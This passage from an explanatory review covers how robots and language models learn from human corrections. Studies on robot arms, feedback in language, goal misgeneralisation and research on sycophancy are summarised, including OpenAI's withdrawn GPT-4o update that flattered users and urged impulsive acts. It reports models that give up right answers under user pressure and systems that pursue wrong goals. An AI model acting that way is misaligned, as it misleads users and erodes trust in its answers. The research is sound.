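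Results were mixed when twelve people corrected a robot arm. When both the cup's tilt and its height were wrong, the robot learned a more accurate reward by updating one feature at a time. When only the height was wrong, this method protected the tilt from unintended changes but learned the height less accurately. People didn't have to push any less in either case, although the robot made fewer changes in the wrong direction.

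Speech avoids some of this trouble because a word such as "lower" picks out one feature. But the reason for the correction can still be unclear, since a person might want the cup lower to avoid breaking it or to see over it. Looking at several corrections together can help. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) does this for pushes by reasoning about how they are connected. Earlier methods compared each push only with what the robot had just been doing.

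### Learning a reward from words

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), Sumers, Ho and colleagues inferred rewards from typed remarks. In their game, a learner steers a robot to collect coloured shapes without seeing what each is worth. A teacher who can see the values watches for eight seconds and then sends whatever messages they like. The researchers first recorded 104 pairs of people playing ten rounds each, then built artificial learners and paired them with 148 new teachers.

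The learner estimates how positive or negative each remark is, works out which features it concerns, and looks for values that would explain it:

$$\text{sentiment}\approx f\cdot w$$

Here $f$ lists the features and $w$ lists their values. The sentiment of "good job" applies to the objects the learner has just collected, that of "Top left would have been better" applies to the objects in that corner, and that of "I think Yellow is bad" applies to everything yellow. The learner then updates its beliefs about the values using Bayesian inference.

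The basic version earned 34.7% of the best possible score on average, and a small neural network trained on the recorded games did about as well. A third version used two assumptions about how people talk: that a neutral mention such as "pink circles" is praise, and that features the teacher doesn't mention aren't worth pursuing. It scored 42.8%. Human learners scored 44.3%, but they could also see their score after each round, which gave them extra information about the values.

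In a separate test, the researchers gave the best artificial learner only one type of remark at a time. It scored 58.2% with descriptions of what was valuable, 50.4% with praise or criticism, and 31.7% with remarks about what it should have done. "Not near the laptop" is closest to the last type. "I don't want coffee on my computer" is a description, and it would rule out more possible reasons for the correction. But teachers gave descriptions in only 34% of rounds, and praise or criticism in 63%.

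The assumption about unmentioned features would also be risky outside the game, because a person who mentions only the laptop probably still cares about the carpet.

### When the real reason is not among the options

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the explanations the robot has. If the true explanation isn't one of them, a wrong one can end up with nearly all of it.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) show how this happens. They asked twelve people to guide a robot arm holding a cup of coffee while keeping the cup away from their own bodies. The robot could consider distance from a laptop and from the table, but not from a person. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and from these the robot inferred with high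 confidence that people wanted to protect the laptop. The participants were demonstrating a whole movement, but a correction could mislead a robot in the same way.

Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to have the robot estimate how well any of its explanations fits. They model the probability of a person's input as

$$P(\text{input}\mid\theta,\beta)\propto e^{-\beta\,C_\theta(\text{input})}$$

where $C_\theta$ is the cost of the resulting movement if the person's priorities are $\theta$. A large $\beta$ means that the input makes good sense under those priorities, and a $\beta$ near zero means that it looks random. If $\beta$ is low for every $\theta$, the robot probably lacks the feature the person cares about.

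For a push, the robot estimates $\beta$ by comparing the force the person used with the smallest force that would have had the same effect on the features in its model. Someone who twists a cup upright may lower it slightly, but will use much more force than lowering it requires. This excess force indicates that height doesn't explain the push, so the robot hardly changes its weights.

Another twelve people tried this on a real robot arm. When they corrected a feature missing from the robot's model, the method kept the robot closer to the path they wanted, and they noticed fewer unwanted changes. When the feature was already in the model, the method made no significant difference. The robot still didn't learn to hold the cup upright. The method only kept it from learning something false, which is useful mainly if the robot then prompts the person to explain what they meant.

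Bobu and colleagues warn that the method becomes less reliable as the robot's set of explanations grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain one that fits a single correction by accident. This is a concern for robots that use language models, which can produce a plausible reason for almost any remark. Such a robot would need several varied corrections to detect that its explanation was wrong.

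### Changing what the robot considers

A robot can also use a correction to change its list of features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes FLEX, a system in which a language model reads a typed correction and edits the list. It can add missing features, broaden ones that are too specific, and remove ones that don't matter. The language model also writes the code that measures each new feature, and the robot then learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each feature.

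The researchers designed a sequence of five situations in which each type of edit becomes necessary. The user wants the robot to keep coffee away from electronic devices but doesn't say so directly.

| On the table | Example of a correction | Edit that fits |
|---|---|---|
| A bowl | "Go near the bowl" (the user's mistake) | Add distance to the bowl |
| A bowl and a laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Add distance to the laptop |
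| A bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Remove the bowl |
| A phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None |
| A phone | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Broaden "laptop" to electronics |

In the fourth and most instructive situation, the robot avoids the phone only because the phone is next to the laptop. The user sees nothing wrong and praises the robot. The mistake appears when someone takes the laptop away.

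In simulated versions of these sequences, FLEX usually matched the user's preference after one or two corrections, so it must often have broadened "laptop" to electronics before the phone was alone on the table. On seven simpler navigation problems, it scored between 0.91 and 1.00 out of 1. The same language model scored between 0.64 and 0.99 when it rewrote the whole list in one step. Breaking the job into smaller edits seems to help, although in separate trials each kind of edit still went wrong about 4% to 9% of the time.

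Twelve people also typed their own corrections, and rated FLEX better at understanding their intent than two simpler methods. However, the researchers told them what to teach, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. A language model would probably guess these preferences from very little information. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX struggles with personal or counterintuitive preferences and ignores how strongly a person feels. For example, if told to "stay even further away from the laptop", it would learn only that the laptop matters.

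The phone is also a weaker test of the goal than it seems, because the robot's description of the scene in the published example lists both the laptop and the phone as metal and electronic. A robot that had learned to keep coffee away from metal would also keep it away from the phone. The mistake would show only when the robot took a needless detour around something metal but not electronic, such as a steel saucepan. With FLEX, a researcher can check for this mistake by reading the list of features. When a correction is stored in a neural network's weights, researchers usually have to infer the rule from what the robot does.

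### What one sentence can fix

Some corrections work repeatedly without giving the robot any goal. Kwon and colleagues studied this with two robot policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated tasks that were not in the policies' fine-tuning data. One annotator sorted the instructions that each policy failed to carry out into four groups. The table gives each group's share for each policy.

| What went wrong | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
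|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the task | Took the bowl in the middle of the camera image, not the middle of the row | 47% | 50% |
| Picked the wrong object | Took a can when asked for milk | 25% | 22% |
| Reached the right target but misjudged distance or force | Gripped a few centimetres too high | 23% | 22% |
| Gave up after the first step | Completed one part of the task and abandoned the next | 5% | 7% |

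Kwon and colleagues argue that their kind of one-sentence correction can fix only errors of distance or force. A language model converts a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into a brief downward push, which the system adds to the movement the policy would have made. The policy's weights don't change. The push can't make the robot take a different bowl, but a robot that can interpret "the other bowl" might well fix that mistake from one sentence. The taxonomy therefore applies only to sentences used in this way.

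The method worked well for some kinds of mistakes. After the researchers moved the base of a real robot, it kept missing objects it had previously picked up. One corrective sentence for each failing run of ten trials raised its success from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30 in two conditions with a familiar object, and from 2 to 24 out of 30 with a new one. The robot failed every attempt to fold a shirt or stack boxes, with or without a correction. The researchers wrote the corrections, so other people's corrections might work less well.

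The system achieved its 30 successes by replaying the same push in every trial, which worked because the robot kept making the same error. If it had learned what the push was for, it would have left good attempts alone. On a simulated task that involved putting a mug in a microwave, the researchers replayed a correction on all 50 attempts. This rescued 5 of the 9 attempts that had failed without it but spoiled 8 of the 41 that had succeeded.

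### A rule that includes a condition

Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, try to capture when a correction applies as well as what it changes. A person takes control of the robot when it is about to fail, steers it out of trouble, and describes the problem in their own words, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, uses the movement and the description to write a rule:

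$$C=G\,(K+\lambda T)$$

The condition $G$ equals 1 when the rule applies and 0 when it doesn't. $K$ is the penalty for repeating the mistake, $T$ is the penalty for not making progress on the task, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For the mug, $G$ could switch to 1 when the robot starts to put it down, and $K$ could increase with the tilt. The rule would then have no effect while the robot washes the mug.

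The system next compares the rule with the recordings. The average of $G \times K$ must be higher just before the person took over than during the correction or after the robot resumed, if it did. The rule must also have triggered at least once before each takeover. If either check fails, the vision-language model revises the rule and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

The rule has to pass these checks for every earlier correction of the same type. The person decides which corrections belong together. This is a good way to remove explanations that fit only one occasion, but it doesn't test the rule against corrections of other types. The trigger check is also fairly easy to pass, because the system sets the trigger level from the same recordings. If the system runs out of revisions, it keeps the last rule even though that rule has failed. Bahety and colleagues say the checks don't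 guarantee that a rule captures what the person intended.

When a rule applies, the system predicts the results of several possible movements, most of them generated by the robot's policy, and chooses the one with the lowest penalty. The lesson is saved as a program, and the policy's weights never change.

The researchers collected five to eight corrections per task in simulation and three to six per task on a real robot. In the main real-world result, their method scored 61.0% on task progress, the share of a task's stages that the robot completed, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The paper doesn't specify whether the next-best method was the uncorrected policy or one fine-tuned on the same corrections.

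Bahety and colleagues tested transfer from the original starting position, with new object positions in the same scene, and with new positions in unfamiliar scenes. In simulation, fine-tuning on the corrections helped only in the original position, while the rules gave the best results in the other two conditions. On the real robot, the rules clearly performed best in the original position and in unfamiliar scenes. With new positions in the same scene, their lead over the uncorrected policy could have been due to chance.

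In the strongest single result, the system wrote a rule from one correction about not hitting the steam handle on a coffee machine. The researchers then steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, and the rule prevented a collision every time. But they created the danger in every trial, so a rule that applied all the time would have passed too. The system's 84% success rate on the full mug task, after eight corrections of various kinds, suggests that its rules didn't interfere much.

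These tests show that the lesson isn't tied to one arrangement of objects, but they don't show which goal the robot has. "Stay clear of the steam handle" and "don't knock into things that could break" would lead to the same movement in all ten scenes. To tell these goals apart, the researchers could put a glass beside the machine, or replace the handle with a soft one that the robot could safely brush against.

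### Passing familiar tests with the wrong goal

AI safety researchers call the more general problem goal misgeneralisation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines it as a trained system competently pursuing a different goal in new situations while doing very badly at the one it was trained for. Unlike an ordinary failure, it leaves the system's skills intact. A robot that drops a mug in an unfamiliar kitchen has a grip problem, but one that carefully carries a leaking bag past the laptop may have learned a rule only about mugs.

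The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the standard example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Every successful attempt during training was consistent with both "get the coin" and "go to that place".

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why more training of the same kind may not help. Training normally maximises average reward, and situations in which the right and wrong goals call for different actions may be rare. Suppose a robot carries mugs past the laptop, except that one object in 200 is a leaking bag. If it protects the laptop only from mugs, it still acts correctly 99.5% of the time, so training does little to change it. The paper studies an alternative, which is to find the situations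 in which the system falls furthest short of the best possible result and train on those. The equivalent for corrections would be to try the robot with awkward objects early and let the person react.

Language models can make the same kind of mistake. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an older experiment in which Gopher, a DeepMind language model, had to work out the value of an expression and ask for any number it didn't know. When it already had every number, it still asked a needless question. It had apparently learned to always ask something. If a number is always missing, that rule is easy to mistake for asking only when necessary.

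A more recent result from Liu, Zhang and Choi may be another case. They suspected that their models, trained on answers informed by users' complaints, had learned to guess at unspoken wishes. The models mostly improved on short questions but did worse on detailed requests, so a developer who tested only short questions would have missed the harm. However, the experiment didn't rule out a simpler explanation, that the models had lost some skill. Checking whether their answers to detailed requests included things nobody had asked for would help settle the question.

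To show which goal a system has learned, a test must use a situation in which the likely rules would produce different behaviour. For "not near the laptop", the test could use a sealed flask. A robot that has learned to prevent damage can carry it past the laptop, while one that has learned to avoid all liquids will go round. A dry plate and a leaking bag would rule out other explanations. No set of tests can rule out every wrong goal, but a few well-chosen objects provide more evidence than hundreds of trials with the same mug. The hardest rules to separate are those that produce the same behaviour whenever the corrector is right, such as seeking approval and seeking the right answer.

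## What happens when a correction is wrong?

People and AI systems both tend to follow wrong corrections, even when they have the evidence to reject them. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over many corrections, but a misconception shared by most correctors gets harder to undo as corrections accumulate. Several of the defences researchers have tried also make a system ignore corrections that are right.

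### False feedback that lasted a week

*Motor Learning and Control* (Magill and Anderson, 2016) describes a 1992 experiment in which Buekers, Magill and Hall had people practise making a movement at the exact moment a moving signal arrived. One group saw their true timing error on a screen after every attempt. A second group saw false figures that always added 100 milliseconds of lateness, so someone with perfect timing would read that they were 100 milliseconds late. A third group saw true figures for the first 50 attempts and false ones for the last 25, and a fourth saw no figures.

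The people without figures learned the task as well as those with true ones, so what they could see and feel was enough. Yet people who were shown false figures adjusted their timing to match them and responded too early, even if they had already seen 50 true figures. The error was still there when the researchers tested everyone without figures a day later and a week later. In a follow-up by McNevin, Magill and Buekers (1994), it carried over to signals that were faster or slower than the ones people had practised with.

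The false lesson passed both a retention test and a transfer test, so a wrong lesson can last just as well as a right one.

van Loon, Buekers and colleagues (1998) ran a similar experiment with 40 people and recorded how they moved. After 100 attempts with true figures and 50 with false ones, people had changed the timing of one part of the movement, the extension. Their movements had also become smaller, but so had everyone else's, so this didn't explain the shift.

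Skill doesn't seem to protect people much from wrong feedback. Magill and Anderson also describe an experiment by Ford, Hodges and Williams (2007), in which skilled footballers tried to kick a ball to a certain height on its way to a target. After each kick, they watched a video of a ball that had reached a different height from their own. They eventually adjusted their kicks to the video.

Magill and Anderson attribute this to people relying on outside feedback when they are unsure of their own senses. A tenth of a second is hard to judge. A trainee waiter who hears "it's tilting" about a level mug can look at the coffee, and would probably notice the mistake sooner. The waiter may also doubt a colleague in ways these learners had no reason to doubt a screen.

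### Mistakes that cancel out and mistakes that don't

Casual corrections can go wrong in at least four ways. Somebody may make a random slip, such as saying "left" when they mean "right". Speech recognition may drop "don't" from "don't tip it". The right words may arrive too late, so the robot applies "keep it upright" to the next movement. Or everyone in an office may wrongly believe that the new mugs, which have metal rims, are safe in the microwave.

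Mishearing and bad timing are only partly random. A speech recogniser that confuses two words in a noisy kitchen will probably confuse them again, and people speak too late much more often than too early. Engineers can allow for a regular delay, as OLAF and *Yell At Your Robot* did.

To compare random and shared mistakes, suppose a robot must choose between two ways of holding a mug, and each correction has an independent 20% chance of naming the wrong one. A system that copies the mix of corrections will be wrong 20% of the time, however many it receives. Imitation training tends to produce this behaviour, because it pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data. A system that picks the most common answer is wrong only if most of the corrections were wrong. For an odd number of corrections $n$, the probability of this is

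$$P(\text{wrong})=\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{\,n-k}$$

Now suppose instead that 70% of correctors share a misconception. The same formula applies, with 0.7 and 0.3 in place of 0.2 and 0.8.

| Number of corrections | 20% random errors, copies the mix | 20% random errors, picks the most common | 70% misled, copies the mix | 70% misled, picks the most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
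| 5 | 20% | 5.8% | 70% | 83.7% |
| 11 | 20% | 1.2% | 70% | 92.2% |
| 21 | 20% | 0.1% | 70% | 97.4% |

Picking the most common answer nearly eliminates random errors, but it makes a system almost certain to adopt a common misconception. If everybody in the office is wrong about the mugs, both systems are wrong every time.

Machine correctors can share misconceptions too. Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the model. Debates between models have a similar weakness, since models with the same biases mostly confirm each other's answers. Adding more copies of the same critic does little to fix this, so the robot needs evidence from another source, such as a look at the rim.

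### How often models give in

AI systems can also follow a wrong correction even when the evidence contradicts it. CoachSI's stalled robots, for example, completed fewer tasks when the researchers named the wrong next step. Most research on this problem is about sycophancy, where a language model agrees with or pleases a person at the expense of being right.

*Not One Belief* (2026) summarises the early studies of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found it in many commercial assistants and traced it partly to human preference ratings that reward agreement. Wei and colleagues (2023) found that models agreed with plainly false sums when a user did, and that larger models and instruction-tuned ones were more sycophantic. Other early work found that just asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy.

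Models differ widely in how often they change an answer when a user objects. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that an objection with no content changed Gemma-2-9B's answers 0.8% of the time, Mistral-7B's 10.7% and Llama-3.1-8B's 38.6%. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that, under pressure from a user, the two models abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones.

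*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) suggests that the length of the model's reply to a correction matters. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and a simulated user responded "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" whether or not the answer was right. Each model then wrote a reply before giving its final answer. The table compares short and long token limits on that reply. MMLU tests general knowledge and ARC-Challenge tests science.

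| Model and test | Reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

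When the Qwen models had room to finish their reasoning, they fixed many more wrong answers and became more accurate overall. The changes for OLMo-2 could be due to chance. But the objection may not have caused the gains. The models had to give their first answer as a single letter, with no reasoning, so their reply to the objection was their first chance to reason. Lee has no comparison in which a model gets the same room to reason but no objection.

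The models also abandoned answers they had rated as highly probable. Even with the longer limit, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given a probability of at least 90%.

Lee gives a simple formula for whether objections help overall. If $a$ is the share of first answers that are right, $c$ the share of wrong answers that get repaired and $k$ the share of right answers that get abandoned, accuracy changes by

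$$\Delta=(1-a)\,c-a\,k$$

Objecting to every answer therefore helps only if the model's starting accuracy $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, that threshold is 76%, and the model started at 66%. The threshold is only about 24% for the two models that gave up more than 40% of their right answers.

But real users don't object to everything. If only 20% of their objections are wrong, $a$ is 0.2 for the answers they object to. At the measured rates, their objections would raise Qwen3-4B's accuracy on those answers by about 32 points, and even the two easily swayed models would gain 2 or 3 points.

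### Stronger models under pressure

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Models sometimes change their answers when asked the same thing twice, so each test had a matched control that left out only the user's objection.

On moral questions, models that often changed their verdict when a user stated the opposite opinion were no more likely than others to change it when a user merely disputed the answer. The average correlation between the two rankings of models was −0.01. Compared with the control, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. "It's the other one" and "are you sure?" evidently expose different weaknesses, so a single sycophancy score can't describe how a model responds to both.

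Because moral questions have no answer key, Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems that required tracking two counters through repeated steps. When the user confidently stated the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, largely because it redid the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies when the user didn't object, compared with 70% to 91% after most of the polite objections. The large majority of the replies that showed working after those objections ended with the right answer.

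Claude Haiku 4.5 usually deferred to the user. Given the same objection, it gave up right answers about 16 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and it switched in 98% of the replies that showed no working. The problems all came from one type of program, so the rates may not apply to other subjects. Still, the two models would look much more alike if we counted only how often they changed their answers.

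### An update that users liked too much

In the experiments so far, a wrong correction affects one conversation. Training on user feedback could make the tendency to give in permanent, because people may approve of a model that agrees with them. Suppose a user is wrong in 20% of disputes and approves when the model gives way but not otherwise. A model that always gives way gets approval every time, while a model that is always right gets it 80% of the time, so training for approval would favour the first model.

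OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, partly for this reason. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

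The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user also made the problem worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

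The checks before release couldn't easily catch this. None of the formal tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company had judged their reaction partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to stop a launch.

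This is good evidence that user approval can be dangerous to optimise for, but it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no rate of sycophancy before and after. The early finding about preference ratings also suggests this danger, but it doesn't measure how training on casual feedback changes how often a model abandons right answers either.

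Training on written complaints may be somewhat safer than training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the self-distillation method that Kleine Buening and colleagues used, a complaint changes the weights only to the extent that the model accepts it when it appears in the context. A model that rejects most wrong complaints would therefore learn little from them, but a model that accepts them, as Haiku 4.5 did on the arithmetic problems, would learn the user's mistakes.

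### Error messages that cause repeats

Accurate corrections can also do harm. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied small language models that use software tools by writing commands, such as one to look up a contact. When a command fails, the system usually adds the command and the error message to the model's context and lets the model try again. This feedback is accurate, though it comes from a tool rather than a person.

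Gumaan measured the probability of the failed command before and after the failure went into the context:

$$G=\log p(\text{failed command}\mid\text{before})-\log p(\text{failed command}\mid\text{after})$$

G is positive if the error message works, but it was negative for all six models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). On average, each token of the failed command became about 2.8 times as likely. Among four candidate commands, the failed one's probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

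The effect came mostly from the presence of the command itself, which accounted for 83% of it. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral "Call recorded", most of the increase remained. A more helpful error message made no measurable difference, but one that quoted the failed command made a repeat more likely. Kara and Ersoy found something similar when a critic quoted a model's wrong step before correcting it.

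Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 simulated office tasks under six arrangements.

| After a failure | Tasks solved | Failed commands that repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the command and error message | 42% | 31% |
| Keep both, with an instruction not to repeat failures | 58% | 24% |
| Replace the command with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
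| Delete the failed attempt | 33% | 80% |
| Keep both, but block exact repeats | 42% | 8% |
| Use the description and block exact repeats | 33% | 7% |

Deleting the failure led to the most repetition. Because the model always chose its most probable next token, putting it back in the same situation made it write the same command. Some randomness in its choices would probably have helped. Blocking exact repeats worked without adding to the text the model had to write, but it didn't help the model solve more tasks. The instruction raised the success rate without clearly reducing repeats, and Gumaan doesn't claim to know why.

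One small model and 24 tasks can't show how common this is. Within each model family, the effect was weaker in the larger model, and even the largest was much smaller than the models that now do a day's programming unaided. Still, when talking to a household robot that runs on a small model, it may be better to say "keep it upright" than "don't tip it".

### When every answer is "incorrect"

Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, tested corrections that contained no information. Two models worked on the same problems for up to 20 rounds. In one condition, each model critiqued its own answers. In others, it was told "correct" every time or "incorrect" every time, regardless of the answer. The researchers also tried majority voting over a model's attempts. The table gives the percentage of right answers in the best round on AIME 2025 (30 competition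 mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 difficult science questions).

| Model and test | Own feedback | Own feedback, voting | Always "correct" | Always "incorrect" | Always "incorrect", voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, AIME 2025 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 90.0 | 91.7 | 89.7 |
| o4-mini, AIME 2025 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5 mini, GPQA Diamond | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.8 |
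| o4-mini, GPQA Diamond | 78.8 | 79.5 | 75.8 | 72.7 | 77.8 |

Tu and colleagues report that under constant "incorrect" feedback, accuracy fell at first, then recovered and even improved. They suggest that this feedback makes models check their work, while constant praise makes them overconfident. o4-mini's results on mathematics fit this explanation, but on science it did worse when told "incorrect" than when told "correct".

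Constant "incorrect" feedback beat a model's own feedback in only one of the four cases, and only with voting. The scores also come from the best of 20 rounds, and nobody could identify that round without the answer key. This measure would therefore overstate the ability of a model whose answers merely varied from round to round.

A message that never changes carries no information, so any gain must come from the extra attempts it prompts. The gains in Lee's experiment may also come from extra attempts. If so, a wrong "are you sure?" leads both capable and compliant models to look for a different answer, which can sometimes help the capable model but harms the compliant one.

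### Defences and what they cost

Telling a model not to change its answer without a reason is the easiest defence, but it made almost no difference in Lee's test. Qwen3-4B abandoned 7.3% of its right answers with the instruction and 7.9% without it, and it corrected about as many wrong answers either way.

Lee also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it runs. At one setting, the share of right answers that Qwen3-4B abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it fixed also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, so its accuracy didn't change. Applying the pattern only when the first answer was probably right raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points if Lee told the system which answers were right. This gap suggests that the hard part is identifying which answers the model should keep.

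When Qwen3-4B had more room to reason, its typical reply grew to about 400 tokens, at least four times the shorter limit. It abandoned more right answers than before, and its overall accuracy improved only because it fixed more wrong ones.

Written working gives a model something to check an objection against. When Huang and Zhang included a full, correct calculation with Claude Sonnet 4.6's arithmetic answers, objections made it give up a right answer only 4 to 6 points more often than in the control, compared with 17 to 32 points when it had just the result. A faulty calculation also protected a wrong answer, though less well. Sonnet 4.6 corrected the faulty calculation in 57% and 38% of its replies to two kinds of challenge, and gave up the sound one in only 6% and 4%. That tradeoff seems acceptable, but the benefit was uncertain on new problems, and Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite effect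 when the user stated an opposing opinion.

A robot can check whether a correction makes sense before learning from it. Bobu and colleagues' robot avoided false lessons this way, but it also didn't learn what the person wanted.

The robot could also ask. Cook and colleagues trained a model to ask more questions, but not about corrections that might be wrong. A rough calculation still shows when asking would make sense. If $q$ is the probability that a correction is wrong, $L$ is the cost of obeying a wrong one and $c$ is the cost of a question, then a question that always exposes the mistake is worthwhile when

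$$qL>c$$

With a 20% error rate, the robot should check with the person when obeying a wrong correction would be more than five times as bad as annoying them with a question. If the mug is full and above a laptop, asking "Did you say tip it?" is easily worth the annoyance. The question would catch a slip of the tongue or a misheard word, but it wouldn't help with the metal-rimmed mugs, because the person would say yes.

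## What happens when correctors disagree?

Suppose one housemate tells a kitchen robot to leave the mugs on the counter and another tells it to put them away. A robot that learns from both may settle on a compromise that suits neither, or it may follow whoever complained most or spoke last. The outcome depends largely on how the robot learns and whether it records who is speaking.

What the robot should do depends on the kind of disagreement. If two people disagree about a fact, such as whether a metal-rimmed mug is safe in the microwave, at least one of them is wrong and the robot should look for evidence. If they disagree about taste, such as how strong coffee should be, each can be right about their own cup. Disagreements about values are harder. One parent may want the robot to report that their teenager came home at two in the morning, while the other thinks it's none of the robot's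 business, and no evidence will settle that. People can also disagree about who may give orders. For example, a guest may tell the robot to unlock a cabinet that the cabinet's owner wants kept shut.

### One person or many

A personal assistant mostly deals with one person who changes their mind, so the latest correction is usually the best guide. When Kleine Buening and colleagues reversed a simulated user's taste after 250 exchanges, the assistant soon adapted. This is useful for someone who has moved from a start-up to a law firm and now needs formal emails. The method can adapt because it derives its target from the current model and the newest complaint, and keeps no record of the old taste.

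It also keeps no record of who is complaining. If the two tastes had belonged to two people, the second person's preference would have replaced the first's in the same way, even if the first person owned the assistant and the second was a visitor.

A chat model serving millions of people in separate conversations can give each of them a different style, if it can tell them apart, but a robot in a shared kitchen has to put the mugs in one place. Many remarks also concern only the person who made them. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real complaints, it classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

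### Averaging two groups

In an idealised hypothetical case, a model learns from two groups of users it can't tell apart. Formal replies are what 60% of users want, and the other 40% want casual ones. Training pulls the model towards writing formally 90% of the time for the formal group and 10% of the time for the casual group.

If training minimises the KL divergence in its ordinary, forward form, the best single compromise is the weighted average:

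$$0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1=0.58$$

With the reverse divergence, which goes by the student's choices instead of the teacher's, the best compromise has these odds of a formal reply:

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^{0.6}\left(\frac{0.1}{0.9}\right)^{0.4}=9^{0.2}\approx1.55$$

About 61% of the replies are formal. The formal group therefore gets a casual reply about two times in five, and the casual group gets a formal one most of the time. The model switches between the two styles more or less at random instead of using a style in between.

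The 58% and 61% assume that the targets stay fixed. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method uses the reverse divergence and recomputes its target from the current model. Suppose a complaint always multiplies or divides the model's current odds of a formal reply by nine. If each round of training reaches the best compromise before the next begins, the odds after $n$ rounds are

$$\text{odds}_n=9^{0.2n}$$

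starting from an even split. The model writes formally 61% of the time after one round, 90% after five and 99% after ten. The casual group slows this drift but never stops it, so the majority eventually gets its way completely. With the forward divergence, the same recomputing would settle at 62.5%.

A complete takeover by the majority is possible but far from certain, because it depends on how the model responds to complaints. A capable model may write casually nine times in ten whenever somebody asks it to, whatever its usual style. In that case the targets hardly move and training stops near 61%. The reversal experiment is some evidence for this. If each complaint only shifted the odds by a fixed factor, undoing 250 exchanges should have taken about 250 more, but the assistant seems to have changed much faster.

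The system also drifts toward whichever group makes more complaints, which may not be the larger group. If the casual users complained twice as often as the formal ones, they would supply 57% of the complaints and the system would drift toward their preferences.

### When a reward model can't see who is judging

Developers who train a reward model on many people's judgements face a related problem. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call it hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's judgement but isn't part of the reward model's input. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves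 the answers for most users but badly harms the few who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the usual way of training a reward model on comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to each of the other answers:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\text{ preferred to }b)$$

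where $m$ is the number of possible answers. The count depends on how many people prefer an answer but not on how much they care.

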